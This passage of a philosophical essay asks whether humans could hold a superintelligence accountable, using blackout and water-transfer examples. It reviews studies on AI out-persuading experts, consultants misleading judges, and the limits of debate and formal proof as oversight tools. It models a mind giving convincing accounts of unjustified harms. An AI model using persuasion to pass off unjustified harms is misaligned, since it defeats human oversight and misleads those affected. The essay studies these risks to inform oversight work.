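The town that lost its reservoir might ask why, and the superintelligence might promptly and politely give a long answer that nobody in the town can check or understand. The townspeople may still have standing to demand an answer, because Darwall's requirement of understanding applies mainly to whoever receives a demand, which here is the superintelligence.

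### Who has to understand?

Darwall accepts that a doctor's advice can rest on "trust me", but he holds people answerable only for demands whose reasons they could appreciate once someone pointed them out. He calls this a "reasonable acceptance" condition on second-personal reasons.

The demand "Give us back our water" easily meets the condition, since a superintelligence would understand it. Demands that a superintelligence makes of humans are more of a problem. Suppose a superior mind blames a farmer for sowing barley one year because the crop will cause a famine abroad, through a chain of effects that no human could trace. Her ignorance gives her an excellent excuse. Isserow (2024) points out in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow* that philosophers generally agree that ignorance of ordinary facts can excuse people, even if they disagree about ignorance of right and wrong.

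The excuse would be weaker if the mind had warned her. She can't trace the chain of effects, but she understands starvation, and if the mind had a long record of being right, she might be to blame for ignoring its warning. The mind still couldn't blame her for failing to see the danger herself, or for disregarding a kind of harm she couldn't conceive of.

Isserow also describes a "curse of knowledge", which leads people to credit others with knowledge that only they had. A mind that knew vastly more than the people it judged would have to correct for this much more, though it might also be better at doing so if it was good at predicting people. Either way, the gap in understanding limits what a superior mind can hold people responsible for much more than it limits what they can demand of the mind.

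### Orders whose purpose nobody knows

People often obey orders without knowing what they are for. A pilot may never learn why an air traffic controller told her to turn left and descend, but she is still accountable if she doesn't do it. If Darwall's condition required her to know the controller's purpose, much ordinary authority would fail it, including most of the authority sergeants have over privates.

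The condition doesn't require people to understand the grounds for an order. A pilot has reason to turn when an air traffic controller tells her to because the controller has authority over the airspace, and she can appreciate that without knowing what the controller has seen on the radar. A superior mind could therefore take over the controller's job and direct aircraft using calculations no human could follow, and pilots would be as answerable to it as they were to the controller.

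Pilots may be unable to check an air traffic controller's orders, but they can see why there should be a controller. Darwall concludes that anyone with genuine authority must be able to justify it to the people under it, in a way that respects their equal standing. People need to be able to follow the case for the authority, though not for each order. A mind that claimed a right to command for reasons beyond human understanding would not meet this requirement, however good its orders were.

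People also have to be able to tell which orders fall within the authority. A pilot knows that a controller can't order her to hand over the passengers' luggage, because she understands what controllers are for. Suppose a government gave a superior mind the power to do whatever was necessary to prevent floods, and the mind ordered a village to surrender its church bells. Nobody could tell whether the order was valid without following the reasoning that connected bells with floods. Villagers who refused could fairly say that they had not recognised it as an order the mind was entitled to give. If the government had instead given the mind the power to close any road for up to two days, people could tell whether a closure was valid even if they never understood the reason for it.

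Some orders look so wrong that trust in their purpose is no defence for obeying them. A private who fires on a crowd can't excuse himself by saying he assumed the sergeant had her reasons. Similarly, a superior mind couldn't hold people responsible for refusing to do what looked to them like murder, even if it had correctly worked out that the killing would save lives.

A superior mind could have more authority over people than the difference in understanding first suggests, if people could understand where that authority came from and where it stopped. People would still have the authority to make demands of it. But holding someone to account also involves judging their answer, and people can't judge an answer they can't follow, just as a patient can't judge a treatment when the doctor only says "trust me".

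### What a blamer has to know

Suppose a superior mind runs a country's electricity grid. On a January night it cuts off one city for six hours, and forty people die. Their families want to know why.

They don't need much evidence to ask. It is enough that the mind turned the power off and people died. They need more to blame the mind. Coates (2016), in *The Epistemic Norm of Blame*, argues that it is inappropriate to blame someone unless it is reasonable to believe that they are morally responsible for what they did. He bases this partly on a similar rule that people shouldn't assert what it isn't reasonable for them to believe. Isserow also holds that a blamer's belief must meet some standard, but leaves open whether that standard is justified belief or knowledge. Blame burdens the person who receives it, and blaming carelessly shows too little concern for the innocent. She thinks careless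 blame can wrong even someone who turns out to be guilty.

The families would have to rule out two kinds of answer. The mind might have a justification, for instance that the whole national grid would otherwise have collapsed. It would then be responsible for cutting off the city but would have done nothing wrong. Or it might have an excuse, such as a faulty sensor that reported a surge when there was none. Cutting off the city would then be wrong, but the mind would be less responsible for it, or not responsible at all. King (2015) draws this distinction in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*. To have grounds for blame, the families need good reason to believe that the mind did wrong and had no adequate excuse.

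People often fail to allow for circumstances even when they judge one another. Isserow cites a 1967 experiment in which people listened to speeches for or against Fidel Castro. They assumed the speakers believed what they were saying, even when they knew the experimenters had assigned the sides at random. In a 1997 study, mock jurors inferred guilt from confessions they knew the police had coerced. Later work has questioned how general the tendency is, but it seems to hold for bad behaviour, which is what matters for blame. If people overlook a police suspect's circumstances, they are unlikely to do better with a mind whose circumstances they can't imagine.

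Blame can open a conversation, but that doesn't mean it needs less evidence than this. If you suspect a friend of giving away your secret, an angry accusation will get her to respond, but Isserow argues that it would be more respectful, and probably more productive, to ask her whether she told anyone. The families can likewise demand an explanation long before they have grounds for blame.

King discusses a murderer, Ernie, whose crime is a necessary part of God's plan for the best possible world. He also suggests in a footnote that Ernie's neighbours, who know nothing about the plan, might legitimately blame Ernie even if he isn't really blameworthy. If so, the families might legitimately blame the mind for a blackout that was in fact justified. But Ernie's neighbours have no reason to suspect that there is a plan, whereas anyone who deals with a superior mind has strong reason to.

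### Reasons no human would see

Philosophers of religion have argued about this suspicion for decades. In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for days before it dies. No good that anyone can think of required its suffering. Rowe inferred that probably no good did, and therefore that a God who would have prevented pointless suffering probably doesn't exist.

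Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that failing to see something is evidence of its absence only if you would expect to see it if it were there. Looking round your kitchen can rule out an elephant but not bacteria. Wykstra compared humans trying to make out God's reasons to a month-old baby trying to make out its parents'. Philosophers call this position sceptical theism. Its defenders believe in God but doubt that humans can detect his reasons.

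In the blackout case, engineers search for a reason to cut off the city and find none. But the mind understands the grid, the weather and the economy far better than they do, so they would probably have missed even an excellent reason. By this argument, their failure is very weak evidence of wrongdoing, and the families still have no grounds for blame.

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* presents the same predicament without God. It consists of imaginary memoirs by humans whose purpose is to serve ants. In one, people breed anteaters on enormous farms, then release them beside ant colonies for the satisfaction of killing the anteaters. In another, people steer infected ants away from the nest to stop a fungus from spreading. The ants can't grasp the idea of an anteater farm or an infection. When a human blocks an ant's path, the ant can't tell whether the human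 is protecting the colony or doing something terrible to it.

Conitzer asks whether people could usefully instruct a superintelligence and doesn't discuss blame. But his ant analogy is a useful corrective to Wykstra's baby analogy, because parents, unlike humans dealing with ants, are usually on the baby's side. Ants that know too little to condemn the humans can't acquit them either.

The comparison with ants exaggerates the gap. An ant can't ask for a reason or understand "more of you would have died otherwise". The families could understand this at once, even if they couldn't follow the forecast behind it. They might understand what kind of justification the mind was offering but have no idea whether it was a good one.

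### An excuse for everything

An obvious objection to sceptical theism is that it would excuse anything a superior mind did. If there might be an unseen reason for forty deaths, there might also be one for forty million. Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy raised a related objection in 2003. They argued that someone who takes unseen reasons this seriously can't be confident that it is right to prevent suffering, since the suffering might serve a purpose.

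Erik Wielenberg added in 2010 that if God may have unseen reasons for permitting suffering, he may also have unseen reasons for lying. This is a particular problem for the families, who might hope to rely on the mind's assurance that it had a good reason for the blackout. If the mind can have reasons they would never guess, it can have such reasons for giving them a false assurance.

Sceptical theists have an answer that a superior mind can't use. They usually think they have independent grounds for believing God to be perfectly good, and a perfectly good being who permits something terrible must have a reason. The superior mind's goodness is in question, so the argument from unseen reasons supports only the claim that there may have been a reason, not that there probably was one. For all the families know, the blackout may have had unseen harms as well as unseen benefits.

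Greater ability also makes some harms harder to justify. King observes that God would have been wrong to include Ernie's crime if he could have created an equally good world without it. The greater good justifies a harm only if the harm was necessary. A human engineer with five minutes to save the grid may have had to cut off the city, but a mind that had seen the shortage coming for a month could have moved generators or asked factories to close for the night. The families can see that a more capable agent would usually have had more alternatives, even if they don't know exactly what those were.

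Rowe later made the related point that, in the comparison with parents, loving parents stay with a child and comfort it when it has to suffer for reasons it can't understand. A superior mind would presumably be very good at explaining things at whatever level people could follow, so if it kept silent or offered only technicalities, that would itself need an explanation.

These replies show that the families can reasonably remain suspicious. They don't show that the blackout was wrong.

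### Making the stronger party prove its case

Perhaps the families shouldn't have to show this. Courts sometimes place the burden of proof on whoever is in a position to know what happened. In the 1863 English case *Byrne v Boadle*, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool onto a man walking past, who had no idea how it had happened. The court held that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, and that the flour dealer had to prove any facts that showed otherwise.

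In almost any dispute with people, a superior mind would be in the dealer's position. If it had the burden of justifying serious harm, "perhaps there was a reason" would no longer settle the matter. The families could say that it had not yet justified the blackout to them, which might be true even if the blackout was justified.

But a burden of proof is useful only if it is harder to meet when you are in the wrong. The flour dealer would have needed evidence, such as witnesses or a frayed rope. If a superior mind could meet its burden by talking alone, it could do so just as easily whether it had harmed people or rescued them.

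A burden that a superior mind could never meet would cause the opposite problem. If people treated every harm as unjustified until they could follow the justification themselves, the mind could never act on anything that it understood and they didn't. In Conitzer's example, humans steer infected ants away from the nest under a similar rule. They may take only actions that the ants can recognise, so they never develop a treatment for the fungus, and many colonies collapse. The families might prefer a few unexplained blackouts to a grid run entirely on principles they could understand.

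Some demands avoid the difficulty because they don't depend on whether the harm was justified. Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, but most people think he owes the owner for the furniture. The families could claim compensation from the mind on similar grounds. They would only have to show that it cut off the power and that people died as a result.

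### What a convincing answer is worth

The mind's own account should reassure the families less if it could often give an equally good account of something indefensible. An example with invented figures shows how this works.

Suppose a superior mind causes 10,000 serious harms of roughly this kind over the years, and 5% of them are unjustified. It gives a convincing account of 99% of the justified harms and 95% of the unjustified ones. People also have an independent check, perhaps comparing the mind's account with meter readings it couldn't have altered. The check passes 95% of the justified harms and 30% of the unjustified ones.

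| What people know about a harm | Justified harms like this | Unjustified harms like this | Chance that it was unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| The mind gave a convincing account | 9,405 | 475 | about 4.8% |
| It passed the check | 9,025 | 150 | about 1.6% |
| It failed the check | 475 | 350 | about 42% |

The last column is the unjustified harms as a share of all those in the row. For the convincing account, this is

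475 ÷ (9,405 + 475) ≈ 0.048.

Hearing a convincing account has lowered the chance of wrongdoing from 5% to about 4.8%. The families might feel far more reassured than this because the account convinced them, but they would have almost no reason to. The account is weak evidence because the mind produces a convincing one nearly as often when it has done wrong as when it hasn't. If it did so equally often, its accounts would provide no evidence either way.

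A convincing account wouldn't do much more to reassure people who started out suspicious. If half of all the harms were unjustified, it would lower the chance that a particular harm was unjustified only to about 49%. Failure to give a convincing account is stronger evidence, and would raise that chance to about 21% in the original example. But such failures would occur in only 120 of the 10,000 cases, and a more persuasive mind would fail even less often.

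The check is cruder than the mind's account and gives the wrong result in hundreds of cases, but it is far more useful because justified and unjustified harms pass it at very different rates. Still, most harms that fail it were justified. On the standard that Coates and Isserow defend, one failed check wouldn't entitle the families to blame the mind, though it would entitle them to press for a better answer. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also failed, the chance of wrongdoing would rise to about 91%. If the same broken meter caused both failures, the second would add no evidence.

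### How easily people are convinced

The invented mind is nearly as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right. Research on persuasion suggests this is plausible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

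The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, had each done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. In the last experiment, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

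The number of checkable claims a persuader made mattered most. Unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" correlated at only 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate, where 0 would mean no relation.

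Participants in these experiments were discussing public policy with a stranger, whereas bereaved families would have stronger feelings, more time and the chance to consult other people. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. And none of the AI systems was defending its own actions. But the systems were also far less capable than a superintelligence, and their listeners already had trouble telling true claims from false ones.

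Other researchers have studied how well people judge an adviser who knows more than they do, as part of work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In a common set-up called consultancy, a single expert argues for an answer and a less knowledgeable judge decides whether to believe it. Experimenters often assign the expert the wrong answer in half the cases. The families would be in much the same position as the judge, except that nobody would tell them the right answer afterwards.

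Judges don't do well in consultancy, where they hear from a single expert. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, in which people were right 51.25% of the time before the consultation and 48.75% of the time afterwards. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), research from 2023 traced many human judges' mistakes to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

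AI systems can also act as judges, but they have similar weaknesses. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two AI judges assessed claims about Covid and the climate. They did better when a consultant persuaded them of something true, and much worse when one persuaded them of something false.

Judges can do better if a second expert argues for the other side, because a rival has a motive to point out what the first expert would prefer to hide. In the experiments on scientific discoveries, such debates raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. But these judges had started lower than those who heard a single expert, and they still got more than two in five questions wrong. Weaker AI judges had mixed results, and some became less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared ways of supervising stronger systems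 across four games. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

So a rival mind might help the families, if they could find one willing to argue against the first. But nobody has tested debate across a gap as wide as the one between humans and a superintelligence, and the results so far suggest that debate would become less reliable as the gap widened.

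### Checking a proof

In mathematics, people can already check some arguments that they can't follow. In August 2026 the AI company OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results that its models had found on open problems. According to Quartz (2026), each problem had been unsolved for at least ten years, and the release included a 249-page manuscript and a set of certificates in Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Anyone who leaves a gap in a Lean proof has to mark it with the word "sorry", which did not appear in the certificates.

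According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the arguments, and the model then turned each argument into a Lean certificate. Someone who couldn't follow any of the manuscript could still run the checker, and the result wouldn't depend on the author's honesty or persuasiveness.

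Ordinary written proofs are much harder to check. Earlier in the year, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. With a Lean certificate, the computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from certain definitions, so experts only need to read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, and make sure it expresses the problem mathematicians were interested in.

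### Why a justification is harder to check

A superior mind might similarly offer the families a proof that, given a certain model of the grid and certain levels of demand, cutting off the city was the available option with the fewest expected deaths. A computer could check the proof, so the families would know that the calculation was correct.

They would not yet know whether demand had really been that high, which no proof can establish but meters might. Finding out whether the mind had considered every option would be harder. A proof that one option was the best of twelve is no help if the mind left out a thirteenth, and people who couldn't have thought of the thirteenth wouldn't notice it was missing.

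The families might also reject the standard. They might say that the mind should have shared the cuts between several cities, that it had promised never to cut off hospitals, or that it always chose the same poor city because fewer people there had generators. A computer can't settle this disagreement by checking the proof, because the proof assumes the standard. Mathematicians normally agree on what they are trying to prove before they look for a proof, but people in a moral dispute often disagree about what has to be proved.

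Independent experts might not agree either. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates each read 180 pairs of legal arguments by AI systems and chose the argument in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by tossing coins. They judged persuasiveness, not soundness, so the result doesn't show that neither argument was better. But it does suggest that we are far from being able to check legal arguments, let alone moral ones, the way Lean checks mathematical proofs.

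Knowing that a justification exists is also different from having one. A theorem is true whether or not anyone understands it, but people usually want a justification addressed to them. Darwall thinks his view of authority supports the kind of moral theory T. M. Scanlon defends, on which right and wrong depend on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A daughter who learned that a computer had verified the case for her mother's death might believe the death was justified, much as a patient believes a doctor. It is much less clear that she would be unreasonable to reject a principle she couldn't understand.

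She might, however, accept a principle stated in terms she understood. For example, she might agree that whoever runs the grid may cut off one city to save the rest, provided that every city takes its turn and hospitals get an hour's warning. Without having to check the mind's forecasts, the families could then look at a list of past blackouts to see whether their city had taken more than its turn, and find out whether anyone had warned the hospital. If the mind replied that a value beyond human understanding had overridden the principle, they could not judge whether this was true, but they could still hold it to the hour's warning.

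## Does accountability that runs one way leave human standing empty?

The families who lost relatives in the blackout could hold the mind to its hour's warning, and the mind might hold them to something in return, such as reporting honestly how much electricity they used. Each side would answer to the other. But accountability might run only one way. The mind might make demands of people and blame them when they failed, while they could not hold it accountable for anything. Or people might make demands of the mind while it demanded nothing of them.

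People are subjects of a mind if they must answer to it and it never answers to them. If they can make demands of it but it demands nothing of them, they are more like its wards. Being a ward may damage a person's standing more than being a subject, even though it sounds much better.

### Subjects

In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, Feinberg (1970) takes his account of a subject from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), in which the sovereign can harm his subjects but can't wrong them. He owes it to God to treat them well, much as you might owe it to a friend to look after her car without owing the car anything. Hobbes cites King David, who arranged for Uriah to die in battle and later told God, "to Thee only have I sinned". On this view, Uriah had no complaint against David, even though he had lost his wife and his life.

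Hobbes's subjects have rights against one another. Feinberg imagines an arrangement in which people have no such rights, and calls it a sovereign right-monopoly. People sign contracts, lend money and marry, but they owe all their obligations to God or a ruler. A husband who breaks his marriage vow has wronged the ruler, and his wife can't complain that he has wronged her. Small children sometimes see things this way. A boy who has kicked his brother may gladly apologise to his father but hate apologising to his brother, because that would mean admitting that his brother is someone he can wrong.

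A superior mind could end up with a monopoly like this without seeking one. Suppose it settles quarrels faster and more fairly than any court. Your neighbour leaves a tap running and floods your cellar, and the mind pumps out the water and sends him the bill. He thinks paying it settles what he owes, so he never apologises. After a few years, you might not think to expect an apology. You and your neighbour would have lost the habit of answering to each other, and any hope that the mind would answer to you.

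Subjects still keep some standing. The mind doesn't reply to their complaints, but by blaming them it treats them as people who can answer for what they do.

### Wards

In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall (2013) calls a duty bipolar when one party owes it to another in particular. Such duties need not run both ways. He allows that people may owe them to very young children and animals, which owe nothing back. A superior mind might similarly owe people a great deal and ask nothing of them.

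A baby can't make demands, so a parent or guardian has to make them for her. Adults could make their own, but a guardian who believes that nobody in his care can be responsible for anything may not recognize what they say as a demand. He is likely to take Strawson's objective attitude toward them and see them as cases to manage or treat.

This attitude needn't be cold. Strawson thought you could pity the person, fear him or even love him in some ways, but you couldn't resent what he did, feel grateful to him or forgive him. You could talk to him and even negotiate with him, but you could only pretend to quarrel with him.

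Suppose a court wrongly declares an old man senile. He writes the judge a lucid letter demanding to go home. The judge reads it with sympathy, notes that the patient seems agitated, and arranges a room with a better view for him. Nobody has blamed or punished him, and he may be comfortable. But nobody will treat his demands as demands, because they will take each one as further evidence about his condition.

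A mind might also ask nothing of people out of forbearance, which is a better reason. It would see them as answerable but let them off, much as a woman who never asks her brother to repay a loan still thinks of him as someone who can owe her money. The difference might show in how the mind responded to an apology. If a man admitted and apologized for lying about the size of his household to get more water, a forbearing mind could forgive him, while a mind that took the objective attitude could only correct its figures for his household.

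Strawson noticed that people sometimes take the objective attitude toward ordinary adults as well, to help make policy or to escape the strain of involvement. But he doubted that human beings could keep it up toward everyone, because it would isolate them too much. A mind that didn't need human company might be able to keep it up easily.

### Three refunds

Calling human standing toward a superior mind "empty" could mean several things. Suppose three passengers demand refunds from a railway company. The first never bought a ticket, so his demand isn't valid. The second is entitled to a refund for a four-hour delay, but a computer files her letter under "customer feedback", so her valid demand gets no uptake. The third passenger's demand gets uptake but changes nothing, because a clerk reads his letter carefully and agrees that he has raised a proper question, but replies that the company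 doesn't pay for delays caused by snow.

None of the three gets any money, but only the man without a ticket lacked the authority to ask for it. The woman who was stuck outside Crewe can complain about both the train and how the company handled her letter, and the man delayed by snow can dispute the company's rule.

### A town loses its water

Suppose a superintelligence manages a region's rivers and reservoirs. One June it sends a third of a town's water to a valley a hundred miles away. A market gardener in the town loses her crop and demands that the superintelligence justify what it did. Assume it can recognise demands and owes the people whose water it manages an account of its decisions.

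The mind might ignore her. Her demand would still be valid, and Darwall holds that anyone who receives a valid demand is answerable at least for considering it, if not for complying. So even if the mind had excellent reasons to move the water, it would have wronged her by giving her demand no thought, and she could demand that it answer for that as well.

Ignoring the gardener is different from refusing to answer her. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, points out that if you tell someone she can't demand a justification on this occasion, you already treat her as the sort of being who can demand one on others. If you throw a toaster out of the window and it hits a passer-by, you might owe the passer-by an explanation, but you don't owe the toaster one. A mind that told the gardener it never discussed water policy with individuals would be curt, but it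 would still be treating her as someone who can demand a justification. If it logged her message as a sign of low morale and sent her something soothing, it would be treating her more like the toaster.

The mind might instead feel sorry for her and give the water back. She would then have what she wanted, but only as a gift. Feinberg illustrates this position with the way masters used to reward their servants. A master might think it fitting to reward especially good service, but he had no obligation to, and a servant who got nothing had no grounds for complaint. If the gardener's water is this kind of gift, the mind can stop giving it to her next June without wronging her. It also owes her nothing for the crop, since people don't owe compensation for not giving a gift.

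The mind might even admit its mistake without answering her. Darwall imagines a victim who finds an admission of guilt and sincere regret in the wrongdoer's diary. This isn't an apology, because the writer wasn't addressing anybody. Similarly, if the gardener found an entry in the mind's records that listed the June transfer as an error, she would know that the mind agreed with her, but it would not have held itself answerable to her.

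Suppose the mind does answer the gardener, and stands by its decision. It writes that sewage had got into the valley's wells, nine thousand people had nothing to drink, and hers was the only town near enough with water to spare. It says it is sorry about the crop but would do the same again. She now has the justification she asked for. Feinberg distinguishes a right from a claim in the sense of a case strong enough to deserve a fair hearing, as a plaintiff's does in court, even if other reasons outweigh it. Such claims can be stronger or weaker, whereas no right is more of a right than another. If the gardener had only a claim to the water, the mind has given her the hearing it owed her. But if she had a right to it that even the valley's need could not override, the mind's decision wronged her, and explaining the decision does not remedy that.

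An answer can also be a formality. The mind was really answering her only if a better complaint, such as one showing that the wells were clean, would have changed the result. She can't tell this from one letter, and even a long list of rejected complaints wouldn't prove much about a mind that was usually right. In *The struggle for recognition and the authority of the second person*, Khurana (2021) warns that people can address one another as formal equals in a way that hides how one-sided their relationship is. A courteous reply to every complaint might hide this well.

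Finally, the mind might write that it had overlooked a disused reservoir, that it should have taken the water from there, and that it had wronged the gardener. As the victim, she could now forgive it or excuse it from paying for the crop. However capable the mind was, it could not do either for her.

She would still depend on the superior mind to decide whether it had done wrong, and it might take back its apology the following week. But the transfer was wrong before the mind agreed with her, so it would still be wrong if the mind changed its view.

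### The master's problem and the slave's

The philosophical case that one-way accountability leaves human standing empty begins with G. W. F. Hegel. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he describes two self-conscious beings who each want recognition from the other. They fight until one gives in and becomes the other's slave to save his life. Khurana calls this a failed resolution because the resulting recognition is one-sided and unequal. The slave recognises the master and gets no recognition in return. The master does little better, because he is recognised by someone whose judgement he considers worthless.

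A superior mind might care very little if a person told it that it had behaved unjustly, because human approval or reproach would not make it any better or worse off.

Hegel's slave can at least improve his position through work. He sees his own powers in the things he makes, and the master comes to depend on him. If a superintelligence did all the work itself, people might not have this option, because they would have the slave's status but, like the master, do no work.

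Khurana explains how Hegel's followers differ from Darwall about what struggles for recognition achieve. Darwall thinks that anyone who makes a demand has already conceded a basic equality, which a struggle may then force them to acknowledge. The Hegelians think that the norms of mutual recognition come out of struggle. If the Hegelians are right, a superior mind might defeat people before they knew there was a contest, and they would never have had the struggle that was supposed to give them standing.

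This is hard to believe about human beings, because it implies that a people an invader crushed in an afternoon would have less of a claim against him than one that held out for ten years. A Hegelian can reply that nobody has to win recognition from scratch, because people inherit norms from earlier struggles. That view is better, but the gardener can then inherit those norms too. The Hegelian would have to explain why norms that protect her from a human water company don't protect her from a mind that has taken over the company's work.

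Hegelians also want more from recognition than Darwall does. Khurana describes how Axel Honneth, a contemporary German philosopher, divides it into love, respect and esteem, and argues that people need all three for full self-realisation. A superior mind could give the gardener love and esteem. It might know her better than her own family did, care about her particular needs and admire what she could do with poor soil, and still see no reason to answer her complaint. Her life would be much less lonely than the slave's, but she would lack mutual accountability, which Darwall thinks is the part of recognition that people can demand.

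### Authority without responsibility

The American philosopher Robert Brandom draws a general lesson about authority from Hegel's story. *A Spirit of Trust* (2019) argues that the master's conception of himself is defective because he claims authority without any corresponding responsibility.

It isn't obvious that one-way accountability should worry human beings. If they are the superior mind's subjects, the mind claims authority over them and answers to nobody, so its authority is defective. But if they are its wards, they make demands of the mind and answer for nothing, and their own authority begins to look like a master's.

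People could avoid this problem by taking responsibility for their demands even if the mind never asked them to. The gardener could say exactly what she had lost, admit that she knew nothing about the valley, and withdraw her complaint if the wells really were contaminated. Her neighbours could hold her to this. But if a thousand townspeople filed false claims for ruined crops and thought themselves above reproach because the mind never reproached anyone, they would deserve Brandom's criticism.

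Brandom's wider theory is more threatening because it holds that people have authority and responsibility only by recognising one another as having them. The townspeople can do this among themselves, but the mind might be outside their practice. The same problem arises with a slave owner who recognises only other owners. Someone who shares Brandom's view could borrow Korsgaard's criticism of slave owners who give orders. That criticism would apply equally to a mind that gave orders to its subjects, but it might not apply to one that looked after people without giving them orders.

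### Orders that turn into requests

Other philosophers would say that if the mind doesn't hear the gardener's words as a demand, she hasn't made one. The British philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that people do things by speaking, such as promising and warning, and that some of these acts succeed only if the listener recognizes them. You haven't warned somebody of a bull if he doesn't hear you, or if he thinks you are reciting a poem. If demands work like warnings, a mind that never took human words as demands would prevent people from making demands of it.

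Kukla (2014), in *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice*, goes further and argues that listeners can change one speech act into another. In Kukla's main example, a woman manages a factory floor where nearly all the workers are men. She has the authority to give orders and uses the right words, but the men hear her as asking for favours. On Kukla's view, they turn her orders into requests by taking them that way, since what a speech act is depends on the difference it makes to what people do. The men may even do what she wants and believe they are being obliging.

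A mind that gave back the gardener's water out of kindness would be doing much the same thing. She would think she had made a demand, then find that she had made a successful appeal for help. The kinder the mind was, the harder it might be for her to explain what was wrong.

*Your word against mine* argues that listeners can ratify a speaker's act or fail to ratify it, but can't decide which act the speaker has performed. The men can prevent the manager's words from being an order, but they can't turn the words into a request. One political objection to the stronger view, on which listeners do decide the act, is that it is meant to expose how listeners silence people but gives those same listeners remarkable power over what others have said.

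The gardener has reason to prefer the modest view. If it is right, the mind might stop her from making a demand, but it couldn't turn her attempt into begging. Even so, the modest view may give listeners too much power. A tenant who throws away the landlord's letters unread has still been given notice to leave. A mind that could understand the gardener but took care not to would be in much the same position.

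Kukla's example also depends on the manager being entitled to give orders. If a customer had told the men to clear the floor and they had treated this as a suggestion, he would have suffered no injustice. The manager did suffer an injustice, because the men's response didn't match her authority.

### A pleasant country without claims

Feinberg invented a country called Nowheresville to find out what people would lack if they had no rights. He makes it as attractive as he can, with inhabitants who are at least as kind as real people and probably kinder. They obey the law, give to charity and follow demanding consciences. Teachers usually give students the grades they deserve, and the students are grateful. Feinberg then adds the sovereign right-monopoly, so that people can own houses, make contracts and get married.

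The inhabitants never make claims. When someone treats them badly, they may use force or trickery to get what they want, but it doesn't occur to them that anyone owes it to them. Feinberg believes they therefore lack something they need for self-respect. People with rights can look others in the eye and feel, in some fundamental way, anyone's equal. He thinks "it is claiming that gives rights their special moral significance".

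Life under a benevolent superior mind could be very like life in Feinberg's Nowheresville, but with better material conditions. His example suggests that the inhabitants would have lost something even if their material needs were always met.

But Feinberg's view can also support the case that one-way accountability leaves human standing empty. If a right matters mainly because you can claim it, a right you claim repeatedly with no response may not be worth much. Feinberg himself says that a right would be very imperfect if its owner couldn't make a claim to it, even just to have it recognised. Yet he also says that people can have a claim without ever making it, for instance because they don't know about it or fear that the courts are too corrupt to enforce it.

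Feinberg's account of claiming makes this less puzzling. Only you can *make claim to* your umbrella, for example by handing over the cloakroom ticket, and doing so can change what other people have to do. But anyone can *claim that* the umbrella is yours, which means insisting that people take notice of the fact. By refusing to listen, a mind might prevent the gardener from making an effective claim to her water, but it would find it harder to stop her and everybody she knew from claiming that the water was hers.

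A gardener who makes a claim says that the mind has failed *her*, and this is why it would be appropriate for the mind to apologise to her or pay for her crop. People in Nowheresville can still criticise one another without making claims. A gardener there could stand up for herself by telling the mind that it had been careless and that a better one would have noticed the disused reservoir. But she could say this even if the mind owed her nothing, just as a theatre critic can write a savage review of actors who owe her nothing.

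Feinberg is less convincing when he says that people need rights in order to respect themselves. He grants that some people in Nowheresville can be proud of what they deserve, and a gardener there could surely be proud of her tomatoes, her honesty and how she brought up her children. She would still have no way to object, on her own behalf, when someone took her water.

### Protest without hope

At the beginning of the twentieth century, Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois disagreed about whether Black Americans should protest against wrongs they could do nothing to put right. Boxill (1976), in *Self-Respect and Protest*, explains that they were arguing about whether such protest was self-respecting, not whether it was effective. Washington accepted that protest sometimes helped. But he thought that people who kept advertising the wrongs done to them when they couldn't take decisive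 steps to end them were relying on other people's sympathy. He considered it more self-respecting to keep quiet and wait for an opportunity. Du Bois denied that protest was an appeal for sympathy. He thought that people who never expressed their outrage would eventually lose their self-respect, however hard they worked against injustice in other ways.

Boxill sides with Du Bois, arguing that people have reason to protest both to show that they respect themselves and to *know* that they do. The second reason matters most to people who have kept quiet for years out of prudence, because they may no longer be sure that prudence is their only reason.

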